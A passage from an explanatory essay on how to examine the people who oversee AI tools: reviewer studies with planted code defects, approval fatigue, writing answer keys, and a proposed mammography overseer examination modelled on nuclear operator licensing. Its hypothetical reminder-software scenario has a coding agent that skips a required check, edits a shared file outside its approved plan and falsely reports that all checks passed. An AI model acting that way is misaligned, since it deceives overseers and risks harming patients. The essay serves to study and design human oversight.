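Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect. People also spent more of the successful reviews not typing (62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent), so an employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes might mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

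People who were more skilled at the underlying task did better, as in several of the medical experiments. Those who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first three tasks. They then saw their results, and in the second half they fixed 51 per cent. They aimed their checks better but did not check more often. This is encouraging for training that includes feedback. However, one participant had concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", so some of the improvement might not last outside an experiment.

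Two hidden defects per person were too few to identify the good reviewers. The published figures imply that six people fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither, with one result missing. The correlation between a person's two results is about 0.11, close to the reliability assumed earlier for one station of a clinical examination.

An examination would need about 33 tasks with hidden defects to reach a reliability of 0.80, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. At the study's average of nearly eight minutes a task, that would take more than four hours, not counting any tasks with correct code. This is a rough estimate, because the study had so few people that the true correlation could be from zero to about 0.4.

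People also struggle to check agents that do research. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. The errors in these answers were the agent's own. Each person saw three kinds of summary of the agent's actions.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time on wrong answers |
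|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, much as the developers had trusted an agent's plan. The researchers then tested a new display on 12 people. It helped them find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

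### Skills that no reviewed test covers

In these experiments, people mostly reviewed finished work. Verí, who found no validated test of individuals that covers the whole job of supervising an agent, also listed what such a test should include. The overseer should be able to:

- grant the smallest set of permissions that the task needs;
- notice when new evidence means that an approved plan no longer holds;
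- keep a working version to return to, and choose whether to continue, narrow the task, go back, restart or ask for help;
- keep the review independent, so that the agent's own reasoning does not steer the reviewer;
- stop agents that work in parallel from interfering with one another;
- distinguish an agent's claim that it has finished from evidence that it has;
- hand over the work with any failed, skipped or unverified checks in plain view.

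*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and more than half wanted an agent's autonomy to be limited, observable and reversible.

The list is one researcher's proposal, based partly on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and existing tests cover parts of it. Nobody has shown that these behaviours form a single ability. Doctors' results on one case are a poor predictor of their results on the next, so an examiner should not assume that someone who is strict about permissions will also know when to start again.

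### An examination scenario

Suppose the radiologist's hospital has a program that sends appointment reminders, and it has sent them an hour late since the clocks changed. An agent has written a new version to fix this. The candidate takes over from a colleague and has 25 minutes to decide whether the new version can go live.

She sees the original request, which included running all 40 automatic checks, and the approved plan, which lists two files in the reminder program. She also sees the agent's closing message, in which it reports that it fixed the fault and that all the checks passed. She can open the full log and every changed file. In a copy of the software, she can run checks, edit code, undo changes and message the agent.

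The log shows that 39 checks passed and that the agent skipped the one that confirms patients who opted out receive no reminders. The agent also changed a third file, which converts times for the whole hospital, including for the program that schedules medicines. Nobody tells the candidate about either problem.

The examination software records which files and parts of the log she opens, which checks she runs, what she asks the agent and what she undoes. It also keeps her final decision and the note she writes for her colleagues.

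| What the candidate does | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs the skipped check, undoes the change to the shared file, confirms that reminders still go out on time and explains all this in her note | Pass |
| Holds the release and reports both problems to the people responsible for the two programs | Pass |
| Returns to the last working version, restarts the agent with access to the reminder files only, then checks the new work | Pass |
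| Asks the agent whether every check ran and accepts its assurance | Fail |
| Runs the skipped check but releases the change to the shared file without consulting anyone | Fail |
| Rejects the work without opening the log or the changed files | Fail |

Suppose that the skipped check would have passed and the change to the shared file was harmless. A candidate who read only the closing message and released the new version would have put working software into use. Examiners who looked only at the outcome would pass her. More generally, Verí notes that an answer can be correct even though the agent bypassed a check or changed something it had no authority to change. The next time an agent does this, a candidate who overlooks it may release software that messages patients who have opted out.

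The record also shows whether a candidate had a reason for rejecting the work, and her note helps show whether she understood what she opened.

The examiners need at least two more versions of the scenario. In one, the skipped check fails when the candidate runs it. In the other, the agent has done everything properly, so blocking the release is a false override.

Permissions need to be tested at a separate station. If the candidate had limited the agent to the reminder files, it could not have changed the shared file, and she would have had nothing to find. Everyone should therefore start this scenario from the same recorded run. Verí suggests testing whether candidates notice that a plan no longer holds by changing one premise while the agent is working. This would require a live agent or a recording with several branches.

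### Repeated approvals and loss of skill

In the examination, the candidate reviews one piece of work with her full attention, but at work an agent may ask for her approval many times a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this wears overseers down. People who approve one request after another stop reading them, a problem that developers call approval fatigue. They also lose the practice that would help them recognise mistakes, because the agent now does the work. And if companies train agents on people's approvals, tired overseers who approve anything fluent will reward the agents for fluency.

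This position paper reports no new experiments. It supports its claims about approval fatigue with companies' documents, developers' accounts of their own work and older research on automation. On loss of skill, it cites several studies of AI use, including one in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues call that evidence initial, and writing an essay is quite different from reviewing an agent's code.

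The conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" is plausible, but this evidence does not establish it. To test it, researchers would have to measure how well the same people catch errors before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

Others share this worry. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would lose their sense of what a contract has left out. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 12 were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. These are concerns, not measurements of lost skill.

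A person who approves most of an agent's actions may still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may have learned which actions need checking.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions they have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved within one session after seeing their results.

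Some of the paper's remedies would also produce useful measurements. One is to plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's work and give an overseer who misses one a break, a different task or more training. But a single miss is weak evidence of fatigue. If an alert overseer catches 70 per cent of such errors and a tired one 40 per cent, the tired one is only twice as likely to miss a given error. That may justify a break, which is easy to arrange, but hardly a training course.

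Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. If an employer scored some of that work, it would have a baseline for each person's unaided performance and could see whether that performance declined over the years. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

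### Who writes the answer key

Every test described so far depends on someone knowing which outputs are wrong, which becomes harder as AI improves. According to the World Economic Forum piece, human experts answer about 65 per cent of the questions correctly on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent. When such an expert and the model disagree and one of them is right, it is the model about nine times in ten, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. An examiner as accurate as those experts who wrote the answer key from her own judgement would therefore often penalise candidates for accepting correct answers.

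She can avoid this by creating the error herself. If she changes one line of a working program, she knows what she has broken, even if she could not have written the program. She still has to be sure that the rest of the code was sound, which is why *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) used audited programs and adjudicated labels to test AI reviewers.

Another difficulty is that the AI reviewers in that test accepted only about 1 per cent of the faulty programs, so a candidate with such a reviewer could catch nearly every planted error by following its advice. But the reviewers also rejected 14 to 16 per cent of the audited programs that were correct. If ten programs in 100 were faulty, the candidate would face about ten true alarms and 13 or 14 false ones, and the examination would mainly test whether she could tell them apart.

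Some planted errors are harder for AI to find. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught all the textbook programming errors. Its detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as an insurance calculation that assumes every year has 365 days. Errors like these are better for examinations because the candidate has to know the field. But an examiner can plant only errors that she understands, and a very capable agent may make errors that she doesn't.

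Examiners could instead judge a review by what happens later, such as a program crashing the following week or a scan revealing a bleed. But it is hard to connect a later problem with an earlier review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after submitting an AI-written code change than after submitting other changes. This could suggest that reviewers had missed errors, but the programmers were also 4.8 points more likely to submit new features, so they may simply have been busier. Some errors are never discovered, and when an overseer rejects an agent's work, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

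Another approach is to test people who know less than the AI and have experts who know more judge the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes this design, called sandwiching, and credits it to Cotra and to Bowman and colleagues. A non-expert supervises a model using an oversight method, and the gap between the results under non-expert and expert supervision shows how well the method works. Researchers use the design to compare methods, but an examiner could hold the method fixed and compare people. For instance, junior doctors might supervise an agent that drafts treatment plans, and specialists would grade the plans the junior doctors approved.

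This works only while the specialists can judge the model's work. Once they can't, the hospital would have to assume that people who supervise well on questions the specialists can answer also supervise well on harder ones.

Experts may also start relying on AI to write the answer key. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists graded AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist used a second AI tool to check an AI reviewer's claims about computer code. Another thought a claim seemed correct but had not read all the code. An answer key checked with a second AI tool will contain any mistake that both tools make.

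*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes that specialists can sometimes rule out wrong answers when nobody can supply the right one. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be certain that it isn't the heart. Examiners could then mark a candidate down for accepting a heart diagnosis, but they could not tell whether she was right to accept a diagnosis that no specialist had ruled out.

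The reminder scenario avoids part of the problem. An examiner doesn't have to be a better programmer than the agent to see that it skipped a check or changed a file outside its task, because both facts are in the log, provided the agent can't edit it. But the agent might also write a flaw that nobody at the hospital can find into the two files it was allowed to change, and a candidate who did everything the examiners wanted would still release the flawed code.

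## Designing and justifying an overseer examination

Radiologists who read mammograms with AI advice are a sensible group to examine first, because their readings can be checked against later results. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a clear mammogram two years later is good evidence that a woman did not have cancer at the time of the first. Supervisors of coding agents are harder to examine, partly because an agent's work may contain faults that nobody knows about.

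The examination below is for one hospital and one tool, which marks suspicious areas and advises whether to recall each woman for further tests. The hospital would use the results to decide which radiologists may work with the tool unsupervised. Nobody has tried this examination, so its numbers are starting points for a pilot.

### The parts

| Part | What the candidate does | Time | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
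| Knowledge test | Answers 20 questions about this tool | 20 minutes | Must pass before going further |
| Unaided set | Reads 60 mammograms without AI | 60 minutes | No pass mark |
| Main series | Reads 100 mammograms with AI advice, 20 times wrong | 100 minutes | Catches at least 16 errors, with at most 12 false overrides |
| Reliability runs | Reads two runs of 60 mammograms, in one of which the tool gets worse | 120 minutes | Reports the decline in time, and reports none in the stable run |
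| Escalation stations | Handles four problems with the tool, talking to an actor | 40 minutes | At most one critical failure |
| Hidden checks | Reads old mammograms mixed into her ordinary work | None extra | Feedback only, at first |

The knowledge test covers which cancers the tool tends to miss, how to overrule it and whom to tell when it fails. A candidate who doesn't pass can study and try again.

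For the unaided set, the hospital could copy a test for Australian breast radiologists. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes its 60 cases, 20 with a biopsy-confirmed cancer and 40 with a clear screen two years later. Candidates would read the set at least a month before the main series, which includes the same 60 cases. If a candidate then misses a cancer that the tool left unmarked, the examiners can see whether she had found it on her own.

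The main series contains ten women whose cancer the tool left unmarked, ten healthy women whom it wrongly marked, and 80 women about whom it was right. The errors are ones the tool actually made on old mammograms. The candidate decides whether to recall each woman and marks any suspicious spot. An unmarked cancer counts as caught only if the candidate marks the right place. Examiners should score the recall decision rather than the exact BI-RADS category, because the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment chose a different category about a fifth of the time even when the suggested one was right.

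In the reliability runs, the tool starts out wrong about one woman in five, as in the main series. In one run, its error rate rises to one in two. A radiologist who is right about 85 per cent of women, and who keeps a perfect count of her disagreements with the tool, would typically need about 31 mammograms to detect the change, so the decline should begin with at least 40 mammograms left in the run.

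At the escalation stations, an actor plays the clinical safety officer, who monitors the AI for drift in Gaube and colleagues' radiology example. In one station, the candidate has found three cancers in a week that the tool did not mark, all in women with breast implants. She should report the pattern, give examples and ask for someone to reread other recent mammograms of women with implants. In another, the tool has made one ordinary mistake that she has already corrected, and she only needs to log it. Without stations like the second, a candidate could pass by escalating every error.

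For the hidden checks, the hospital might plant 50 old mammograms a year with wrong advice. If these checks were as reliable as the airport tests were on average, the hospital would need two and a half years to reach a reliability of 0.7 for each radiologist.

### Rules that cannot be offset

A simpler score, the total number of correct answers, would give 80 out of 100 to a candidate who accepted all the advice in the main series and caught none of the errors. Counting just the errors caught only partly solves this. A candidate who rejected all ten false marks but found six of the ten unmarked cancers would score 16 out of 20 and pass, although she had sent four women with cancer home.

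American nuclear operators have to meet rules that prevent this. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses them after a written paper and an operating test, part of which takes place in a simulated control room where examiners introduce faults. Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, some of the work in the simulator consists of critical tasks. These test whether candidates can carry out actions "significant to the safety of the plant and the public", such as shutting down a coolant pump when the reactor is losing coolant through a small break. Each critical task must have four elements:

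- a cue, such as an alarm, that it is time to act;
- feedback that lets the crew see whether their action is working or the plant is getting worse;
- a way to succeed in that scenario;
- a measurable standard, including the point at which the candidate has failed.

An instruction to start a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch would not meet the last requirement, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have complied.

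A candidate with more than one critical failure fails the simulator test, however good the other scores are. A candidate with only one can still pass, but loses all three points for the skill concerned, unless it is a communication skill. Each competency is a weighted average of such skills and has to score above 1.8 out of 3. Losing all three points for a skill therefore fails the candidate if that skill carries 40 per cent or more of the weight.

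Two other NRC rules would suit breast screening. Candidates remain accountable for mistakes that a colleague corrects, so a missed cancer would still count against a radiologist even if the second reader found it. Examiners can also add a critical task afterwards if a candidate creates a new danger, as a radiologist might by persuading the whole department to ignore the tool.

The NRC does not accept "understanding" or observing a response as a standard for a critical task, because examiners can't measure either objectively in the simulator. The AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias would not qualify as a standard for the same reason.

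The feedback requirement is harder to apply to radiology. The NRC doesn't treat classifying an emergency as a critical task, because the candidate gets no feedback on whether the classification was right. A radiologist who sends home a woman with a cancer the AI didn't mark gets no feedback either. The hospital should still treat catching these cancers as a critical task, because missing one is the mistake most likely to lead to a death.

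The hospital could ask a panel to choose, from the ten unmarked cancers, four that every radiologist ought to see, and fail anyone who misses more than one of those four. A radiologist with a 97 per cent chance of finding each would fail about 0.5 per cent of the time. She would fail 11 per cent of the time if no misses were allowed, which is a good reason to allow one. But a radiologist with a 70 per cent chance of finding each would meet this rule 65 per cent of the time, so the hospital also needs the overall limit of 16.

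The nuclear rules are a precedent for the design, but they don't prove that it works. Anderson's *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (February 2026) lists a review of the current standards' effectiveness among the NRC's continuing work.

### Setting the pass marks

The Angoff method is a common way to turn expert opinion into a pass mark. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* describes three stages. Judges first agree on what makes a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough. Each judge then estimates alone how well that candidate would do on each item. Finally, the judges discuss any large disagreements, and the average of their estimates becomes the pass mark.

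Suppose the judges think a borderline radiologist would have a 90 per cent chance of catching each of eight planted errors, an 80 per cent chance for another eight and a 60 per cent chance for the remaining four:

*pass mark = (8 × 0.9) + (8 × 0.8) + (4 × 0.6) = 16*

Judges need practice at making these estimates. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a study of nursing examinations in Korea, the standard deviation of the judges' first estimates was above 20 points on 36 items of the first mock examination, but on only three items of the second.

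The wording of the question matters too. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, object to asking judges how a borderline candidate would perform. They would ask what every candidate must achieve, and have judges consider how important an item is instead of how difficult it is. In breast screening, for example, a judge might predict that a borderline radiologist would miss a certain cancer four times in ten and still think that nobody who misses it should work alone. The usual question would lower the pass mark for that cancer, while Burr and colleagues' question could put it on the list of cancers that everyone must find.

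*Criteria for identifying radiologists with acceptable screening mammography interpretive performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2015) describes how six American breast specialists used a version of the Angoff method to set limits for radiologists' everyday work. The panel considered sensitivity (the share of cancers found) together with specificity (the share of healthy women cleared), so higher specificity could make up for lower sensitivity, but only within narrow limits. A radiologist with a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent needed a specificity of at least 85 per cent, while one with a sensitivity of 75 to 79 per cent needed a specificity of 88 to 97 per cent.

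The panel also saw how many working radiologists would meet the limits under discussion. Of 350 radiologists, 51 per cent met the panel's older, separate limits, and 69 per cent met the combined ones. The panel had sensible reasons for the change, but judges who can see how many colleagues will fail may be tempted to set lenient limits. The hospital's judges should record their estimates before they see any results.

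The borderline group method is better suited to the escalation stations. Each examiner marks the candidate on a detailed scale, then separately rates the whole performance as a clear pass, a borderline performance or a clear fail. The pass mark is the average detailed score of the borderline candidates. If five of them scored 9, 10, 11, 11 and 14 out of 20, the pass mark would be 11. This method bases the pass mark on performances that examiners have watched. However, a small hospital may have only two or three borderline candidates, and one unusual score would move the pass mark a lot.

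*Critical Tasks*, a presentation by NRC official Tindell, advises examiners to set time limits "for competent applicants, not heroes". By the same reasoning, a hospital should not fail a radiologist for taking 35 mammograms to report a decline that a perfect counter would need 31 to detect. Time limits also depend on the site. One nuclear plant gives operators 15 minutes to isolate a ruptured steam generator after a valve opens by accident, while another gives them 70 minutes from entering the relevant procedure.

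### How often the results would be wrong

If every planted error is equally hard and catching or missing one doesn't change a candidate's chance of catching another, the binomial distribution gives her chance of passing. The table shows this chance for different long-run catch rates and pass marks.

| True catch rate | Pass mark 16 of 20 | Pass mark 18 of 20 | Pass mark 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
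| 90% | 96% | 68% | 98% |
| 80% | 63% | 21% | 59% |
| 70% | 24% | 4% | 11% |
| 60% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

With 20 errors and a pass mark of 16, the examination distinguishes quite well between a radiologist who catches 90 per cent of errors and one who catches 60 per cent. It is much worse at classifying radiologists in between. Raising the pass mark to 18 fails nearly all the weak candidates, but also about a third of those who catch 90 per cent of errors. Doubling the number of errors makes the examination less likely to pass weak candidates or fail strong ones, but requires another 100 mammograms if the share of errors stays the same.

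A candidate who rejected every output would pass under any of these figures. She would catch all 20 errors but also override 80 correct outputs. Few people would go that far, but milder versions occur. In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, 15 Mexican radiographers with six months' training found about as many cancers in a test set as American radiologists had, with a median sensitivity of 73.3 per cent. But their median false-positive rate was 49.5 per cent, higher than the radiologists'. If the test had counted only the cancers found, the two groups would have scored about the same.

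The examination therefore needs a limit on false overrides. If the limit is 12 in 80 correct outputs, a candidate who overrides 10 per cent of correct outputs in the long run would stay within it about 95 per cent of the time. The chance of staying within the limit falls to 16 per cent for a candidate who overrides 20 per cent of correct outputs, and to 2 per cent for one who overrides 25 per cent.

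The limit of 12 false alarms out of 80 is 15 per cent, which corresponds to a specificity of 85 per cent, the lowest that Miglioretti and colleagues' panel accepted. But the panel's figure was for everyday work, and people raise more false alarms in tests. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, and their specificity ranged from 34 to 85 per cent, so almost all of them would have fallen short of the panel's minimum. Correct AI advice should help, as it did in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, but the hospital should see what good radiologists achieve in the pilot before it sets the limit.

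Every extra rule also causes some competent people to fail. A radiologist who catches 90 per cent of errors and overrides 10 per cent of correct outputs would satisfy both limits about 91 per cent of the time, if her results on the two are independent. If the examination adds two more independent parts, and she has a 95 per cent chance of passing each, her chance of passing everything falls to about 82 per cent.

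A candidate who fails one part should be able to retake only that part, with new cases. But resits also help weak candidates. A radiologist who catches 60 per cent of errors has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching 16 out of 20 at least once in two attempts, and about a 15 per cent chance in three. A candidate who fails twice should have to practise before trying again.

### The four inferences

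Kane's scoring inference requires the marks to reflect what the candidate did with the advice. For the mammograms, this depends mostly on the answer key, and biopsies and follow-up screens already provide a good one. If people who saw only the tool's outputs could guess which ones were wrong, that would count against the scoring. At the escalation stations, a second examiner should mark a sample of recordings. If the two examiners often disagreed about which candidates had raised the problem properly, the hospital could not use those marks. Nobody has yet collected this evidence.

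To show that results generalize, some radiologists would have to sit two versions of the examination with different mammograms. If many passed one and failed the other, passing would depend too much on which mammograms were used. *Radiologist Self-training* offers a little reassurance. In 562 readings of seven mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, it found no significant overall difference between those who read at a workshop and those who read at work. But it compared group averages, and the sets tested cancer detection, not responses to wrong advice. If each planted error has the reliability of 0.10 assumed earlier for one station, an examination with 20 of them has a reliability of only 0.69. A hospital that wants to use the examination to bar people from work should plan for at least 36 planted errors.

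For extrapolation, the hospital would need to show that radiologists who catch more errors in the examination also catch more in the hidden checks and later miss fewer cancers. Without such a relationship, even after allowing for unreliable scores, the examination would have failed at its main purpose. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, an observational study, provides some evidence of a similar relationship for reading mammograms in general, but nobody has shown the same for catching an AI tool's errors.

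Evidence from ordinary work will accumulate slowly. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* points out that cancers are so rare in screening that an individual doctor's results can be very imprecise. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and six women in 1,000 have cancer, so she sees about 30 cancers. If the tool leaves a tenth of them unmarked, she will have three chances a year to catch its most dangerous kind of error. The hidden checks would give her many more.

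Verí proposes comparing test results with samples of people's work after 30 and 60 days. This could work for the hidden checks if several hospitals pooled their data. During the pilot, everyone should keep working whatever their result, with a second reader for safety. If the hospital removed those who failed, it would never learn whether they were worse at the job.

The decision inference requires evidence that acting on the results does more good than harm. Hospitals could introduce the examination at different times, in random order, and compare missed cancers, unnecessary recalls and waiting times. The examination would fail this step if barring radiologists delayed so many results that women were worse off, even if the remaining radiologists were better overseers. This could easily happen, because nearly a third of the working radiologists in Miglioretti and colleagues' sample fell outside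 the combined limits, and few screening services could lose a third of their readers. The panel intended its limits to identify radiologists who might need more training.

That is also the most the evidence would support for overseers. A hospital could reasonably use the results to choose what an overseer should practise, or to give her a second reader for a few months. Before anyone uses rules like these for serious decisions, Verí calls for researchers to justify the limits, measure how often the rules pass or fail the wrong people, and check that they work better than simpler alternatives.

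### When the tool changes

The unaided set measures how well a radiologist reads mammograms, so its results can still apply after the software changes, but the other results depend on the software used.

| What changes | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The AI model | Knowledge of its new weaknesses, and the main series with errors from the new model |
| The interface, such as new heatmaps or advice shown at a different moment | The main series on the new screen |
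| The error pattern, for example after the hospital buys a new mammography machine | Cases of the new kind of error, and the questions about them |
| Whom to contact about problems | The escalation stations |

The hospital can't repeat the whole examination after every update. It should first run the new version of the tool on a set of old mammograms with known answers. If the tool still makes the same kinds of mistakes at about the same rate, the hospital can keep the old examination results. If not, it can plant the errors found in this run in a new examination.

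The hospital could then give each of 30 radiologists ten of the new errors, mixed with some correct outputs. Ten errors are too few to judge one person, but the group's catch rate, based on all 300 observations, would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the group did as well as before, only people whose earlier results were close to the limit would need a longer test. If the group did much worse, the hospital should consider the update as the cause before it considers a problem with its staff.

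Examination results also go out of date even when nothing else changes. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's findings by the second year than at first. The NRC expects plants to evaluate operators on the simulator every year. An NRC requalification test consists of two scenarios of roughly 45 to 60 minutes, based partly on recent events and changes to the plant. Operators who fail must retrain and pass a new evaluation before they return to licensed duties.

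A year is a reasonable first guess for overseers as well. The hospital could check it by retesting some radiologists after six months and others after one or two years. The hidden checks might also give an early warning, though one person's performance would have to drop a lot to be distinguishable from chance variation.

### Cost and fairness

The whole examination takes each candidate five hours and 40 minutes and requires her to read 280 mammograms. That is under 6 per cent of the 5,000 a year that European countries require according to *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*. Testing 30 radiologists at the escalation stations would also take 20 hours of examiners' time and require actors.

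Writing the cases and keeping them secret might cost more than holding the examinations. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), nuclear examiners may not reuse test material even on the following day, and people who know a test's content may not train those about to take it. A single hospital could hardly afford this, but several that use the same tool could share a bank of cases, and they could reasonably expect the supplier to contribute the tool's known errors.

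A minimum reading volume is a much cheaper qualification, and many countries already require one. The United States requires 960 mammogram readings every two years and Australia 2,000 a year. But studies have reached conflicting results on whether radiologists who read more mammograms find more cancers, and reading volume doesn't measure what radiologists do when an AI tool is wrong. An employer with little money would do better to run only the main series than to rely on reading volume.

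An examination is fairer in one respect than judging radiologists by their ordinary results. Everybody reads comparable cases, so a radiologist whose patients are harder to diagnose is not at a disadvantage. But the limit on false overrides could be hard for new radiologists to meet, since they often recall more women for several years after training, as Miglioretti and colleagues note. An unnecessary recall is just as frightening whoever orders it, so the hospital shouldn't relax the limit for them, but it could let them work with a second reader until they pass.

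Candidates should also practise on the same screen beforehand, receiving feedback and seeing some wrong advice from the AI. Otherwise the examination would partly test who had met such cases before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes known-wrong cases in the training that overseers need.

### Who gets the blame

The most troubling objection is that the examination could protect the organizations that supply and use the AI system from blame. If a certified radiologist accepts an AI tool's advice and misses a cancer, the supplier and the hospital can both point to her certificate as evidence that she was competent to catch the error. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem with commercial chatbots, whose providers disclose that the system makes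 mistakes and recommend that users check its answers.

The law partly answers this concern. In the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the AI Act makes the provider mainly responsible for oversight, including deciding which measures are appropriate. Passing the examination does not remove that duty, or the hospital's duty to support the radiologist. But this may not help her much if the hospital responds to a missed cancer by first investigating the person who signed the report.

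The certificate could help if it states the conditions under which the radiologist passed, such as the version of the tool, about a minute for each mammogram and full authority to overrule the advice. If the hospital later allows her only 20 seconds for each one, her result no longer applies to that work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the AI should not harm a person's career under a throughput metric. A hospital that ranks its radiologists by mammograms read per hour would break that condition even if the tool stayed the same.

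The results can also protect the overseer from unfair blame. Someone who catches 90 per cent of errors is excellent by the standards of this examination, but she will still miss one in ten. The hospital and the supplier would know this before she started work, so they could not reasonably treat each miss as negligence. They would also have figures for each kind of error. If four in five certified radiologists overlook a certain type of cancer when the tool leaves it unmarked, the supplier needs to fix the tool, because retraining the one radiologist whose patient was harmed would do very little to protect the next patient.
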